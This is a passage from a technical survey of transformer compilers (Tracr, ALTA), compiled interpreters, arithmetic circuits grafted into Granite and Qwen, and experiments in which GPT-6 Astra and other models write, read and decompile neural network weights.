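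| Token is the marker | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Input |
| Token is padding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Input |
| Index is 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Input |
| Index is 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Input |
| Index is 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Input |
| Index is 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Input |
| Index is 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Input |
| Constant 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Input |
| `is_x` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | First MLP |
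| `frac_prevs` | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Second attention layer |

The first twelve rows never change after the input stage. The other two develop as follows, leaving out the marker:

| After | `is_x` | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Attention 1 (idle) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| MLP 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Attention 2 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
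| MLP 2 (idle) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

The network's final stage simply reads off the `frac_prevs` dimension.

By default, positions in a Tracr model can read from later positions as well as earlier ones, and the x-counter uses the `prevs` selector to exclude the later ones. An optional setting makes attention one-directional, as in text-generating models, so each position can't read from later ones. The x-counter then no longer needs `prevs` to exclude them, but RASP's usual program for the length of a word stops working because it needs access to the whole word.

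The sorting program for lists without repeats uses both attention layers. On "3 5 4 2", the first attention layer and the first MLP count how many numbers are smaller than each number, which gives the target positions 1, 3, 2, 0. In the second attention layer, each position attends to the number that belongs there and copies it, giving 2, 3, 4, 5. This model has 25 dimensions for lists of up to five numbers drawn from 1 to 5. Six of the dimensions hold the target position, including one for target position 5, which never occurs because at most four numbers can be smaller than a given one.

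### Squeezing a compiled model

Trained networks do not reserve dimensions so generously. Lindner and colleagues therefore compressed compiled models, partly to make them more realistic and partly to study superposition in networks whose variables they already knew. They placed a single matrix W between the layers and a smaller residual stream. Each layer's output passes through W on its way into the stream, and each layer reads from the stream through Wᵀ. They froze all the compiled weights and trained only W, using a loss with two parts:

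loss = (error in the final output) + Σᵢ (hᵢ − ĥᵢ)²

Here hᵢ is the output of layer i in the original model and ĥᵢ is the output of the same layer in the compressed one. The second part of the loss therefore penalizes any difference between the two models' layer outputs.

The x-counter shrank from 14 dimensions to about 6 with essentially no loss of performance, but performed worse with fewer. At 8 dimensions, the variables that matter for the task ("token is x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs`) mostly had their own directions, and the dimensions for the tokens a, b and c were gone. The position codes overlapped, which does little harm because only one is active at a time. These results match what Elhage and colleagues had found in much simpler networks. A new result was that `is_x` and "token is x" shared part of their space, apparently because they carry nearly the same information. Principal component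 analysis, a standard compression method that keeps the directions along which the data vary most, did not separate useful variables from useless ones in this way.

After compression, the sorting model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean that the vectors point in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to how the models represent the target position. The compiled model uses a separate dimension for each possible target, while the compressed one seems to encode the target as a number along a single dimension.

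The compressed network behaved the same but used a different mechanism, even though only W could change and the loss penalized the difference. The change was modest, since the compressed model still seems to compute target positions and then move each number to its place. But a monitor that looked for "target position 3" in the old dimension could fail on the new model, and a test of sorting accuracy would not reveal the problem. The researchers noticed the change because they could compare the model's layer outputs with the original's. No such reference exists for an ordinary trained network. Compiled models are useful for testing interpretability tools because their mechanisms are known, so it was a setback for Tracr that the compiler's labels no longer describe a compressed model exactly.

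### What Tracr leaves out

Tracr models have no layer normalization, a step in which most trained transformers rescale each position's vector before passing it to a layer. Rescaling would change numerical variables, so a 1/2 in the `frac_prevs` dimension would become a different number that depends on the rest of the vector. Compiled weights therefore need adapting before they can go into an ordinary language model.

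Tracr also forbids most combinations of selectors, such as "same letter or earlier position". Adding the grids of two tests could handle "and", since positions that pass both tests would score 2 and positions that pass one would score 1. With the marker at 1.5, the head would read only from positions that pass both. But this method fails for "or". If one position passes both tests and another passes one, their scores after multiplication by 100 are 200 and 100, and softmax gives practically all the attention to the first, although RASP would divide it equally. Lindner and colleagues proved that no other choice of scores solves the problem in general when the two tests use separate variables.

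A programmer can get around this by first creating a variable with one dimension for each pair of values, but ten letters and ten positions would then need 100 dimensions. Sometimes another rewrite needs fewer. The RASP program for sorting lists with repeats combines selectors to break ties, while Lindner and colleagues add a small multiple of the position to each number so no ties remain. With a few such rewrites, they compiled programs for all the tasks in the original RASP paper.

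Tracr rejects most programs it cannot handle, but it cannot always detect in advance whether an attention head will have to average categorical values. If a head does, the compiled model gives wrong answers without any warning. Even when the source program is correct, the reliability of the compiled model therefore depends on the compiler and the checks on its output.

The compiled models are sparse, oversized and limited to discrete answers. Language models output a probability for every possible next token, and many of their components raise some of these probabilities and lower others. RASP cannot express this. Lindner and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever compile a full language model with Tracr.

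### ALTA adds loops and smaller tables

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024; journal version February 2025) presents a second Google DeepMind compiler, which addresses two of these limits. A program in ALTA, short for "A Language for Transformer Analysis", consists of a set of variables, a set of attention heads and a function for the MLP.

ALTA replaces Tracr's lookup tables with rules of the form "if these conditions hold, set this variable to that value". Each rule becomes one neuron, and a variable keeps its value if no rule applies. Suppose five variables each hold a letter and the network has to recognize 1,000 five-letter words. A full table would need 26⁵ neurons, almost 12 million, whereas ALTA needs 1,000, one for each word's rule.

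The other addition is loops. Every layer has the same weights, so a program can repeat a step as often as the network has layers. ALTA can also compile to a Universal Transformer, a design that keeps applying its layer until a stopping condition holds. The example that Shaw and colleagues use is parity, the odd-or-even task. Each position starts with a 1 if its letter is x and 0 otherwise, and only the first position counts as finished. Two attention heads fetch the bit and the finished flag from the position on the left. If the left neighbour is finished and the current position is not, the MLP flips the current bit when the neighbour's bit is 1, then marks the position as finished. On "x a c x", with finished positions in bold:

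| After | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | **1** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 1 | **1** | **1** | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | **1** | **1** | **1** | 1 |
| Layer 3 | **1** | **1** | **1** | **0** |

The final 0 means that the number of x's is even. Neither B-RASP nor C-RASP can express parity, but the proofs of this assume a fixed number of layers. Here the number of layers grows with the input and is N − 1 for N letters.

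Shaw and colleagues also wrote a program that adds two numbers of any size, using N + 2 layers when the longer number has N digits. The compiled model made no errors on a sample of numbers with 1 to 50 digits. A larger program solves SCAN, a benchmark in which a model must turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program parses the command into a tree, then traverses the tree to write the output. Its variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, too many for a lookup table, but the compiled model has fewer than 2,000 MLP neurons. It gets every example in the dataset right, though the longest ones take up to 512 layers.

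Like Tracr, ALTA leaves out layer normalization, has little support for arithmetic on real numbers, and cannot represent a probability distribution over outputs.

### Which programs can a transformer learn?

Shaw and colleagues proposed two ways of investigating why training may not find weights that a compiler can produce.

One is trace supervision. They run the program on the training inputs, record every variable before and after each step, and train the network to reproduce those values. In their experiments, they trained only the MLP this way and compiled everything else, so the network had far less to learn than in ordinary training.

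The other method needs no training. Shaw and colleagues call a set of rules minimal for a training set if removing any rule, or any condition from a rule, would change some result on that set. They proved that if the rules are minimal and the training loss is the error in the MLP's outputs plus a penalty on large weights, the compiled MLP weights are a strict coordinate-wise local optimum, meaning that a small change to any single weight increases the loss. If the rules are not minimal, the compiled weights are not such an optimum, because the data leave some of them undetermined. The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach the optimum when there is one.

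This suggests a test. Delete everything in a program that the training data do not require, and see whether the stripped-down version still works on new inputs. Shaw and colleagues applied it to three parity programs, with training strings of up to 20 symbols and test strings of 21 to 40:

| Program | Method | Where the stripped-down version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential, absolute positions | Passes a bit along, finding the left neighbour by its position number | On every string longer than 20 |
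| Sequential, relative positions | Passes a bit along, looking one place to the left | Nowhere |
| Sum and modulo | Counts the 1s in one layer, then looks up whether the count is odd | On strings with more 1s than any in training |

The failures occur where the training data leave weights undetermined. No training string has a 21st position, so the data do not require any weights for it. The sum-and-modulo program needs a separate rule for each count, and the data do not determine the rules for counts above 20. Looking one place to the left, however, works the same way at every position. Networks trained on each program's traces failed in the same places as the program's stripped-down version. The test also gives a reason to exclude some programs that Zhou and colleagues excluded partly by intuition when they designed RASP-L.

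Ordinary training, on inputs and answers alone, worked less well. Every variant that Shaw and colleagues tried behaved like the sum-and-modulo program. The networks handled some longer strings but not strings with more 1s than they had seen in training, even though a network with shared weights and enough layers could have learned the sequential method. This behaviour does not establish that the networks actually counted the 1s and looked up the result, but it is evidence against the simple theory that transformers learn the program with the fewest rules. The networks behaved more like the sum-and-modulo program, which has 31 rules but needs fewer layers, than the sequential program with relative positions, which has only 7 rules in its stripped-down form.

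The stripped-down program solved all of SCAN's hardest test sets, so the training data would have been enough to determine the necessary rules if the intermediate steps had been supplied. Shaw and colleagues then trained transformers on commands and answers alone. These transformers had up to 256 layers for reading the command and 256 for writing the output, but all of them generalized poorly to the test sets, and adding layers did not help.

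## Compiling computers and exact arithmetic into language models

Tracr and ALTA usually build a new network for each program. An ordinary computer runs many programs on the same circuits, because the program is part of its input. A transformer can do the same if its weights implement an instruction set. Giannou and co-workers built such a network in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023).

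### One set of weights for many programs

Their transformer runs SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction that takes three addresses, A, B and C. The machine subtracts the number at A from the number at B and stores the result at B. If the result is zero or less, it jumps to the instruction at C, and otherwise it moves on to the next one. With unlimited memory, this is enough for any computation. Adding 3 and 5, for example, takes two instructions and a spare cell that starts at 0:

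| Step | First cell | Second cell | Spare cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Subtract the first cell from the spare | 3 | 5 | −3 |
| Subtract the spare from the second cell | 3 | 8 | −3 |

The first subtraction causes a jump because −3 is below zero, so the programmer sets C to the next instruction.

The input contains both the program and its memory. One pass through the layers executes one instruction, and the output becomes the input for the next pass, so a longer program doesn't need a deeper network. Giannou and co-workers needed nine layers per instruction. Shaw and colleagues reduced this to three with ALTA and let programs rewrite their own instructions, which the earlier construction did not allow. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) presents an eight-layer looped transformer that has 22 kinds of instruction and runs programs compiled from C. It keeps the machine's entire state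 in a table of fixed size, so every step takes the same amount of computation however long the program has been running.

Looped machines overwrite their memory on every pass. A language model cannot change tokens it has already generated, so a computer inside one has to keep its memory in a record that only grows.

### Memory addresses on a parabola

*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer of this kind from the company Percepta. Its weights implement an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set that C and C++ compilers can target. The transformer receives a WebAssembly program and writes a trace of its execution, using at most five tokens per instruction. When it adds 3 and 5, the trace records 3, then 5, then 8, then the output and a halt. The network has seven layers, a 36-dimensional residual stream and about 64,000 weights, not counting its vocabulary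 tables. It can only run programs and cannot hold a conversation.

To read memory cell 3, the transformer has to find the trace entry that last wrote to cell 3. Each attention head has only two dimensions, which is just enough. An entry for cell j gets the key (2j, −j²), a point on a parabola, and a request for cell i uses the query (i, 1). The attention score is their product:

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

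This is highest when j equals i. (The post prints the key without the minus sign, but the lookup works only with it.) For cell 3, the scores are:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | (2, −1) | (4, −4) | (6, −9) | (8, −16) | (10, −25) |
| Score | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |

The head then takes only the value with the highest score, whereas softmax would mix in the others. If the program has written to the cell more than once, the head also needs a rule that favours the latest entry. Other heads keep running totals, such as the depth of the stack, by averaging all the changes so far and multiplying by the number of tokens.

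Ordinary attention compares each query with every earlier key, so the millionth step takes a million comparisons. When the keys are two-dimensional, the highest-scoring key always lies on their convex hull, the outline of a rubber band stretched around them. Scores rise to a single peak along this outline and then fall, so a search can repeatedly discard half of the remaining candidates and find the peak among a million points in about 20 comparisons.

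Tzamos reports that the model generates more than 30,000 tokens per second on a CPU and solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes. The speed depends on special software that updates the outline as the trace grows. Standard transformer software would still compare each query with every key. Tzamos leaves open whether exact softmax attention could run this efficiently.

### Percepta compiled its weights

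The post is inconsistent about where the weights came from. Tzamos writes that the model "learns an interpreter", which suggests training, and in the next sentence mentions "the compilation machinery we built for generating those weights". Secondary accounts such as *The Internalization of Computation* describe the interpreter as compiled, but they depend on Percepta's own statements.

The released code is better evidence. On GitHub, Percepta describes it with the words "Compile programs directly into transformer weights". An outside programmer's partial copy, *MLX Python port of Percepta's transformer-vm*, lists "analytical weight construction" (calculating the weights from formulas) among the parts still to be reproduced. Percepta therefore compiled the interpreter, and the word "learns" was imprecise. In the version Tzamos describes, only the interpreter is in the weights, while the program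 it runs is in the input.

### Four obstacles inside a trained model

Grafting adds compiled weights to a trained language model. The model could then calculate in the middle of a sentence without calling an outside program. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, grafted addition, subtraction and multiplication of numbers with up to six digits into IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, without any training. Tracr's methods would not work in these models, for four reasons.

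Normalization, which Tracr's models lack, divides each position's vector by its root-mean-square size, so a stored 7 might become 14 or 0.07. The scaling factor is unknown in advance and varies more than 250-fold. The layers also lack biases, and Sah proves that no single MLP layer of this type can give a clean yes-or-no answer at every scale. Storing a reference value of 1 beside each number solves this problem. Normalization multiplies both by the same factor, so 7 and 1 become 14 and 2, or 0.07 and 0.01, and their ratio is still 7.

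A row of neurons computes this ratio. Each neuron's input weights are about 1.73 times as large as those of the neuron before it. If the scale grows by the same factor, every neuron does what its neighbour did before, so the total hardly changes. When Sah replaced the row with neurons tuned to a single scale, arithmetic accuracy fell to 8.3% on Granite and 20.0% on Qwen.

Tracr gives each position number its own dimension. Granite instead uses rotary encoding, which rotates a head's queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, so attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens. A circuit that lines up digits needs heads that read from an exact distance, such as two tokens back. If all the rotation frequencies have positive weights, wrong distances score 0.61 or more when the right one scores 1, and some attention goes to the wrong tokens. Sah made some of the weights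 negative, so every wrong distance up to 1,024 tokens scores −0.355 or lower. When a position has nothing to fetch, the head reads from that same position and gets zero.

In Qwen, 24 of the 32 layers have no attention. They carry a running memory forward and also take direct input from a short window of the last few tokens. Sah's circuit moves digits through these windows and leaves the eight attention layers unchanged.

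Both models use all 2,560 dimensions of the residual stream to some extent when processing ordinary text, so making room for a circuit erases something they use. When Sah cleared space in Granite, the model got 97.5% of the arithmetic right, but its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 14.3 to 1,743.

Some models, including Qwen but not Granite, have tied output weights, meaning that they use one table both to turn tokens into vectors and to score candidates for the next token. In these models, if a graft adds a mark to the table so that its circuit can recognize the digit 7, the mark also changes the score of 7 as the next token. Sah puts the same mark in two new dimensions and multiplies them by 255 and −255 at the output, so the two effects cancel unless the circuit writes an answer in those dimensions.

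### New dimensions beside the old ones

The residual stream was full, so Sah widened it by 1,140 dimensions in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen. The circuit reads and writes only the new dimensions, while the original layers use only the old ones. In Granite, the circuit runs alongside the model's ordinary processing, reading the problem in the first 11 layers, calculating in the next 19 and writing the answer in the last 10.

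Normalization still connects the two parts, because it averages over all dimensions. There are now 3,700 dimensions instead of 2,560, and the new ones contain little, so the average is smaller and every old value comes out about 20% too large. Sah corrects this by multiplying the old normalization weights by √(2560/3700), or about 0.83. Without the correction, perplexity on a set of test documents rises from 42 to 82 for Granite and from 30 to 276 for Qwen. A slight disturbance remains whenever the circuit is active, and Sah derives bounds on this disturbance and on the rounding errors.

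Granite's circuit has 1.33 million nonzero weights, or 0.036% of the model, and Qwen's has 2.39 million, or 0.057%. But ordinary software stores the widened tables in full, including the zeros, which would increase Granite from 3.66 billion weights to 7.23 billion and Qwen from 4.21 billion to 10.22 billion. Running the circuit as a separate sparse component avoids most of this increase. Granite's memory use then rises from 6.83 GiB to 7.89 GiB, and its time to process a 512-token prompt rises from 34 milliseconds to 53.

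### Six-digit arithmetic on Granite and Qwen

Sah tested the grafts on 1,200 new problems. The part of the answer that the circuit produces was right 99.17% of the time in Granite and 100% in Qwen. Granite's errors came from 16-bit rounding and disappeared when the circuit ran at 32-bit precision. A stricter count also rejects answers with added decimals. Granite scored 90.75% on this count because it sometimes continued a correct whole number with a decimal point and more digits, and Qwen scored 99.5%.

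For comparison, Sah fine-tuned both models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small number of additional ones, here about six million. Training on 12,800 arithmetic examples produced scores of 42.2% and 61.7%. Those figures come from a separate test, in which the grafts scored slightly lower than in the main one:

| | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 24.7% | 73.7% |
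| LoRA | 42.2% | 61.7% |
| Graft | 96.7% | 99.7% |

Fine-tuning with LoRA made Qwen worse, so it was probably a weak baseline. It ran for only 400 steps, and more careful fine-tuning might do much better. Passing the problems to Python scored 100% without changing any weights, so accuracy alone is a poor reason to graft a calculator into a model. Sah argues, however, that grafts would suit secure settings where letting a model run outside code is a risk.

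The grafts did almost no damage to other abilities. Across 4,392 questions from five reasoning and knowledge tests, Granite's accuracy went from 56.47% to 56.92% and Qwen's from 66.14% to 66.37%. The largest drop on any one test was 0.8 percentage points. The circuits also stayed inactive on all 11,134 texts that should not have activated them.

The circuits are narrow, however. A circuit must recognize a problem to solve it, and neither responds to "888+-25=" written without spaces. Across eight ways of writing a problem, accuracy was 94.07% for Granite and 96.60% for Qwen. Compiling a circuit fixes the maximum number of digits it can handle, and it cannot loop as Percepta's interpreter can. The method also has to be adapted to each model design. In Google's Gemma 4 E4B, Sah got a small logic circuit to work perfectly in the lower layers, but it failed in the upper ones, which share their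 keys and values. Full arithmetic has not yet been built into that model.

### Training an algorithm in

Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, distilled an algorithm written in RASP into a pretrained language model by training the model to reproduce what the compiled version of the algorithm does. They did this with three algorithms. Afterwards, part of the residual stream held the program's variables in a form they could decode, and the model did better than their baseline on inputs unlike those in training.

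Distillation lets gradient descent handle the obstacles that Sah had to overcome by hand, but it loses the guarantee that comes with calculated weights. The decoded variables are good evidence that the model adopted something like the intended method rather than another way of producing the right outputs, but they do not show that it follows the program on every input.

### A processor and a story generator inside Qwen

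Other projects have put entire machines into language models by adding layers. *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes two by the programmer Divyansh Agrawal. Qwenputer is a 32-bit processor compiled into extra layers of Qwen3.5-4B, and QwenPU adds a unit for operating on many numbers at once. QwenPU can run a C program that implements stories260K, a tiny language model with 260,000 weights that writes children's stories. Qwen has to process about 25,000 of its own tokens to produce each character of the story.

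Chawla and Dhiman avoided the processor by compiling a story generator directly into the layers, so that one Qwen token yields one character. Numerical precision was the main difficulty. Qwen's 16-bit format represents every whole number up to 256 exactly, but not 257. They therefore trained their own generator with neurons that output only 0 or 1 and sums that stay within narrow ranges. A neuron with threshold θ fires when its sum z reaches θ, and two ReLUs can reproduce this exactly:

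ReLU(z − θ + 1) − ReLU(z − θ)

With a threshold of 5, a sum of 4 gives 0 − 0 = 0 and a sum of 9 gives 5 − 4 = 1. Each hidden layer of the generator then fits into a single MLP layer of the host. In runs of 300 characters, the compiled version produced the same characters as a separate integer version.

This generator predicts text less well than stories260K (1.145 bits per character against 0.894; lower is better), and it loses track of a story's characters within a few sentences. The combined model takes up 18.1 GB in the main version, whose host, Qwen3.5-0.8B, would need only about 1.6 GB at two bytes per weight. With the 4B host, it takes up about 56 GB, compared with QwenPU's 26.7 GB. An outside program still decides when to start a story, by asking Qwen whether the user wants one. The program handled 56 of 60 test messages correctly, but sent requests for a haiku and for the history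 of the Eiffel Tower to the story generator.

### Part written, part trained

Percepta's interpreter contains only compiled weights. Each of the other systems is a single set of weights that owes something to both compiling and training:

| System | What people wrote or compiled | What training produced |
|---|---|---|
| Percepta's interpreter | All the weights | Nothing |
| Sah's grafts | The circuit in the new dimensions | The original model |
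| Tracr-Injection | The algorithm that the model learned to imitate | The final weights |
| QwenPU | The processor in the added layers | The host model, and the small model that the processor runs |
| LM² | The layout of the added layers | The host model, and the story generator before its translation |

KBANN also combined rules with training, but backpropagation could alter every weight that came from the rules. In Sah's grafts, the written weights stay fixed, and anyone who knows the layout can list or remove them. LM² is harder to classify because a compiler placed the story generator's weights in the host, but training determined their values. The added layers therefore run exactly as specified, but nobody wrote the method they use.

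The trained part still depends on the written part, even when we know which weights belong to each, because it has to read what the written part produces. Sah's first graft for Granite wrote its answers one digit per token. Granite normally receives numbers in chunks of up to three digits, and it misread many of the results as decimals or as separate numbers. On 60 school mathematics problems, its score fell from 68% to 37%, even though the circuit had calculated correctly in 18 of the 19 problems that Granite got wrong only with the graft. Writing the same answers in Granite's usual chunks raised the score to 70%.

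## Language models that write and read network weights

In the systems above, a compiler, a formula or gradient descent set every weight. On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a general-purpose language model can also set weights. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write, read and edit the weights of other networks without gradient training. They call this weight-space programming, and predict that language models reasoning about weights will soon do the work of optimizers, the algorithms that adjust weights during training.

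The post describes this ability as "native". Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the word covers two different techniques. In some experiments Astra worked in a single reply with no tools, while in others it wrote and ran Python code that analysed or changed the weights, as a human engineer would.

| Task | Weights in the network | Used Python? | Ran the network? | Result |
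|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write players for three small games | About 20,000 | No | No | 517 points at Breakout |
| Write a player for 9 × 9 Go | 1.5 million | Yes | 0 to 50 times | Beat small trained networks |
| Name the game a network plays | 17,253 | No | No | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape a network draws | 23,824 | No | No | 3 of 3 |
| Name the language a small model learned | 7.2 million | Yes | No | 3 of 3 |
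| Repair a car controller | 171,664 | No | No | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Pick the flattering one of two language models | 270 million | Yes | No | Failed |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics | 800 million | Yes | Up to 50 times | 7.9% to 48.1% |

Astra read raw weights without tools only when naming games, naming shapes and repairing the car controller. It used Python in every experiment on a real language model, including the Qwen experiment, which drew the most attention.

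### Writing a Breakout player

Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to write the weights of a network that plays Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball in play and knock out bricks. They used the version in MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games on a 10 × 10 grid. They gave Astra a description of the game, its source code and the layout of a network with 20,486 weights, all set to zero. Astra had to supply the weights in one reply. Its network averaged 517 points. The researchers also trained networks of the same architecture for 500 million steps with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm for learning from rewards, and the best of them scored 25.

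The baseline was probably weak. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, cite a fine-tuned PPO network that scored about 679 on MinAtar Breakout, although the set-up and scoring may have differed. Even the MIT group's own PPO networks beat Astra at the other two games, by 55 to 53 in Asterix and 89 to 53 in Seaquest. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that Astra wrote only one network per game and that the post lacks the obvious comparison with the same strategy written as ordinary code.

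Goworek and colleagues ran both the repeats and the comparison in a three-day sprint. Astra's three new Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Its networks averaged 66 at Asterix, a little better than in the original experiment, and 26 at Seaquest, about half the original score. When the team asked for Python programs instead, every model's programs scored higher than its networks. Astra's networks scored half to two-thirds as much as its programs. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released two months before Astra, could devise a good strategy for Breakout but couldn't yet express it in weights: its program scored 580, while its networks scored only about 31.

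To test whether Astra had memorized a Breakout network from its training data, the team invented one version of the game with left and right swapped and another with the board upside down. The network Astra had written for standard Breakout scored 0.5 on the first and 0.0 on the second. The new networks Astra wrote for these versions averaged 515 on both. Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 also wrote two networks for the swapped game that scored about 450, but in 5 of 9 runs it used up its output allowance before giving any weights.

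### From 815 weights back to Python

Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in Astra's Breakout network are nonzero, and only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer do anything. A PPO-trained network uses nearly all of its weights. Astra's weights are as large as 1,000, while the PPO-trained network's weights have a median size of 0.08 and are all smaller than 9. Large weights make a smooth unit act like a switch. If KBANN's weights and biases had been 50 times larger, its smooth units would have produced 1 and 0 accurate to 40 decimal places.

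Goworek and colleagues suspected that Astra had first devised a program and then translated it into weights. They asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 separately to turn the network back into Python. Both received the weights, the architecture and the game's source code. The models could use Python to analyse the weights but not to run the network or simulate the game. These limits were set by instruction, and another AI agent later confirmed that the models had followed them. Opus finished in about six minutes and Astra in about four.

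Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the team tested, a match accuracy of 100%. Over 1,000 games, the programs and the network had the same average score, 502.9. The two models also gave the same account of how the network works, and it agreed with the design that Astra had described when writing it:

1. Two first-layer units track which way the ball is moving.
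2. Four others predict the column where it will land, allowing for bounces off the walls.
3. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column.

No weights connect the bricks to any of this, so they don't affect the network's output. When the team withheld the game's rules and source code, both models still recovered programs that reproduced the network's outputs, though they used more tokens.

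The same two models decompiled three other written Breakout networks, which scored 336, 14 and 1, and again matched the networks in every tested state, including their mistakes. This is good evidence that even the bad networks contain an explicit plan. We can infer little from it about trained transformers, which are far harder to decompile because nobody started with a program for them.

### Handwritten digits, a task without a short program

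A decent Breakout strategy takes a few lines to state, so Astra's success could mean that it writes a program and translates it into weights, or that it understands more generally which weights a network needs for a task. Tasks with no short program can distinguish these explanations, because Astra should do badly at them if it can only translate programs. For example, nobody can write down a few rules that recognize a 4 in everyone's handwriting. Tasks like this are a large part of why people train networks.

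Goworek and colleagues asked it for a network that recognizes handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images. Astra saw none of the images and again had one reply and no tools. The results on 10,000 test images were:

| Method | Images used to build it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 10% |
| Astra's written weights, three runs | 0 | 55.7%, 47.2%, 46.0% |
| Comparing each image with the average image of each digit | 60,000 | 82.0% |
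| Training a network of the same architecture | 60,000 | 96.7% |

Astra designed each network the same way. The first layer detected ink in certain regions, strokes, bars and the insides of loops, and the second compared these features with several hand-drawn variants of each digit. The networks recognized most 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of the 9s. Astra did equally well when the team asked for networks that recognize digits turned on their side, so it was not copying a memorized network.

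The result favours the first explanation, though it is not a clean test. The other two classifiers in the table learned from 60,000 images that Astra never saw, so some of the gap comes from missing data rather than difficulty with weights. Having Astra write a digit classifier in Python, also without images, would show how much each contributes. Still, 50% is far above guessing, so Astra can turn rough knowledge of what digits look like into weights that partly work.

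### Twenty unpublished games

Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, compared weights with programs more thoroughly on 20 games that nobody had published. Language models read each game's source code, minus the levels held back for testing, and then wrote a player in one of three forms: weights for a fixed network of 57,289 parameters, a network of their own design, or a Python program. After up to three rounds of feedback, the four strongest models solved these shares of episodes on the new levels:

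| Model | Fixed network | Own network | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 56% | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 43% | 84% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 68% | 97% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 33% | 74% | 98% |

Replaying the solution to the most similar known level solved only 2.5%, so the networks were responding to what was on the board. But a network that a model wrote in one attempt solved half of a game's episodes only in games where the model's one-attempt Python program did too. Lehmann describes the networks that the models designed themselves as programs in network form. Of these networks' parameters, 93% are exactly zero, and 90% of the rest are small whole numbers or powers of two. Python programs with the same limits on loops and computation solved 91% of episodes, compared with 79% for the networks.

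One reason to prefer a network to a program is that training might improve the network. Lehmann trained the fixed network with PPO, and its success rate fell from 50% to 1%. The written weights are very fragile. Adding random noise one ten-millionth the typical size of the weights cut the success rate from 51% to 31%, mostly by disturbing the exact zeros.

The written weights handled changes in appearance better than learned ones. When Lehmann redrew familiar levels with different colours, shapes and orientation, Astra's networks lost about 1 percentage point, while a network trained on those levels fell from 92% to 13%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Astra could read in the source code that the appearance would vary, while the trained network had only seen examples.

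### Naming a game from its weights

In the reading experiment, Takehi and colleagues trained four networks, one each to play Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. They gave Astra each network's 17,253 weights as text and asked which game the network played. Astra got all four right. In the replication, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the correct game in 12 of 12 attempts. Their accuracy fell to chance when the team shuffled the weights, so the models were using the weights and not just guessing a popular game.

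The first layer reveals a lot about the game. Each of its inputs stands for one kind of object in one grid cell, and the prompt labels the kinds as agent, moving objects, reward targets and obstacles. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of Python to measure the overall size of the 32 weights leaving each input, then drew the results as a heatmap. Breakout's paddle appears as a row along the bottom, and Pac-Man's corridors form a maze. Goworek and colleagues explain that this works because an input is always zero if its object never appears in its cell, so training leaves its weights at their small starting values.

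To find out whether Astra reads anything beyond this layout, the Turing team trained networks on three games that were not in the MIT experiment and asked about each one three times:

- **Whac-A-Mole.** Astra found the nine holes and named the game every time. But it thought the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when in fact the player whacks it with the "do nothing" action.
- **A falling asteroid that must hit a spaceship.** Astra correctly described moving down past hazards to a target on the bottom row, and called the game Frogger. It never noticed that the ship fires the hazards.
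- **A shooter who cannot leave the middle row.** In one run, Astra reasoned that "up" and "down" must do something other than move, and guessed that they fire shots. In the other two, it took the targets for things to catch.

Astra could tell where things were but mostly not what the actions did. Claims about smaller models need even more care. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, got correct answers for Breakout, Pong and Pac-Man from a model with 27 billion weights, each after 46 to 65 minutes of computing. Goworek and colleagues found that the same model was right in 38% of 132 attempts, compared with 15% on shuffled weights. The model does get some information from the weights, but it is much less reliable than Willison's three successes suggest.

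Network size is another limit. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites tests by Liu and Yang in which Astra, without tools, read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457. The game networks are larger, but naming a game probably takes much less understanding than working out what every weight does.

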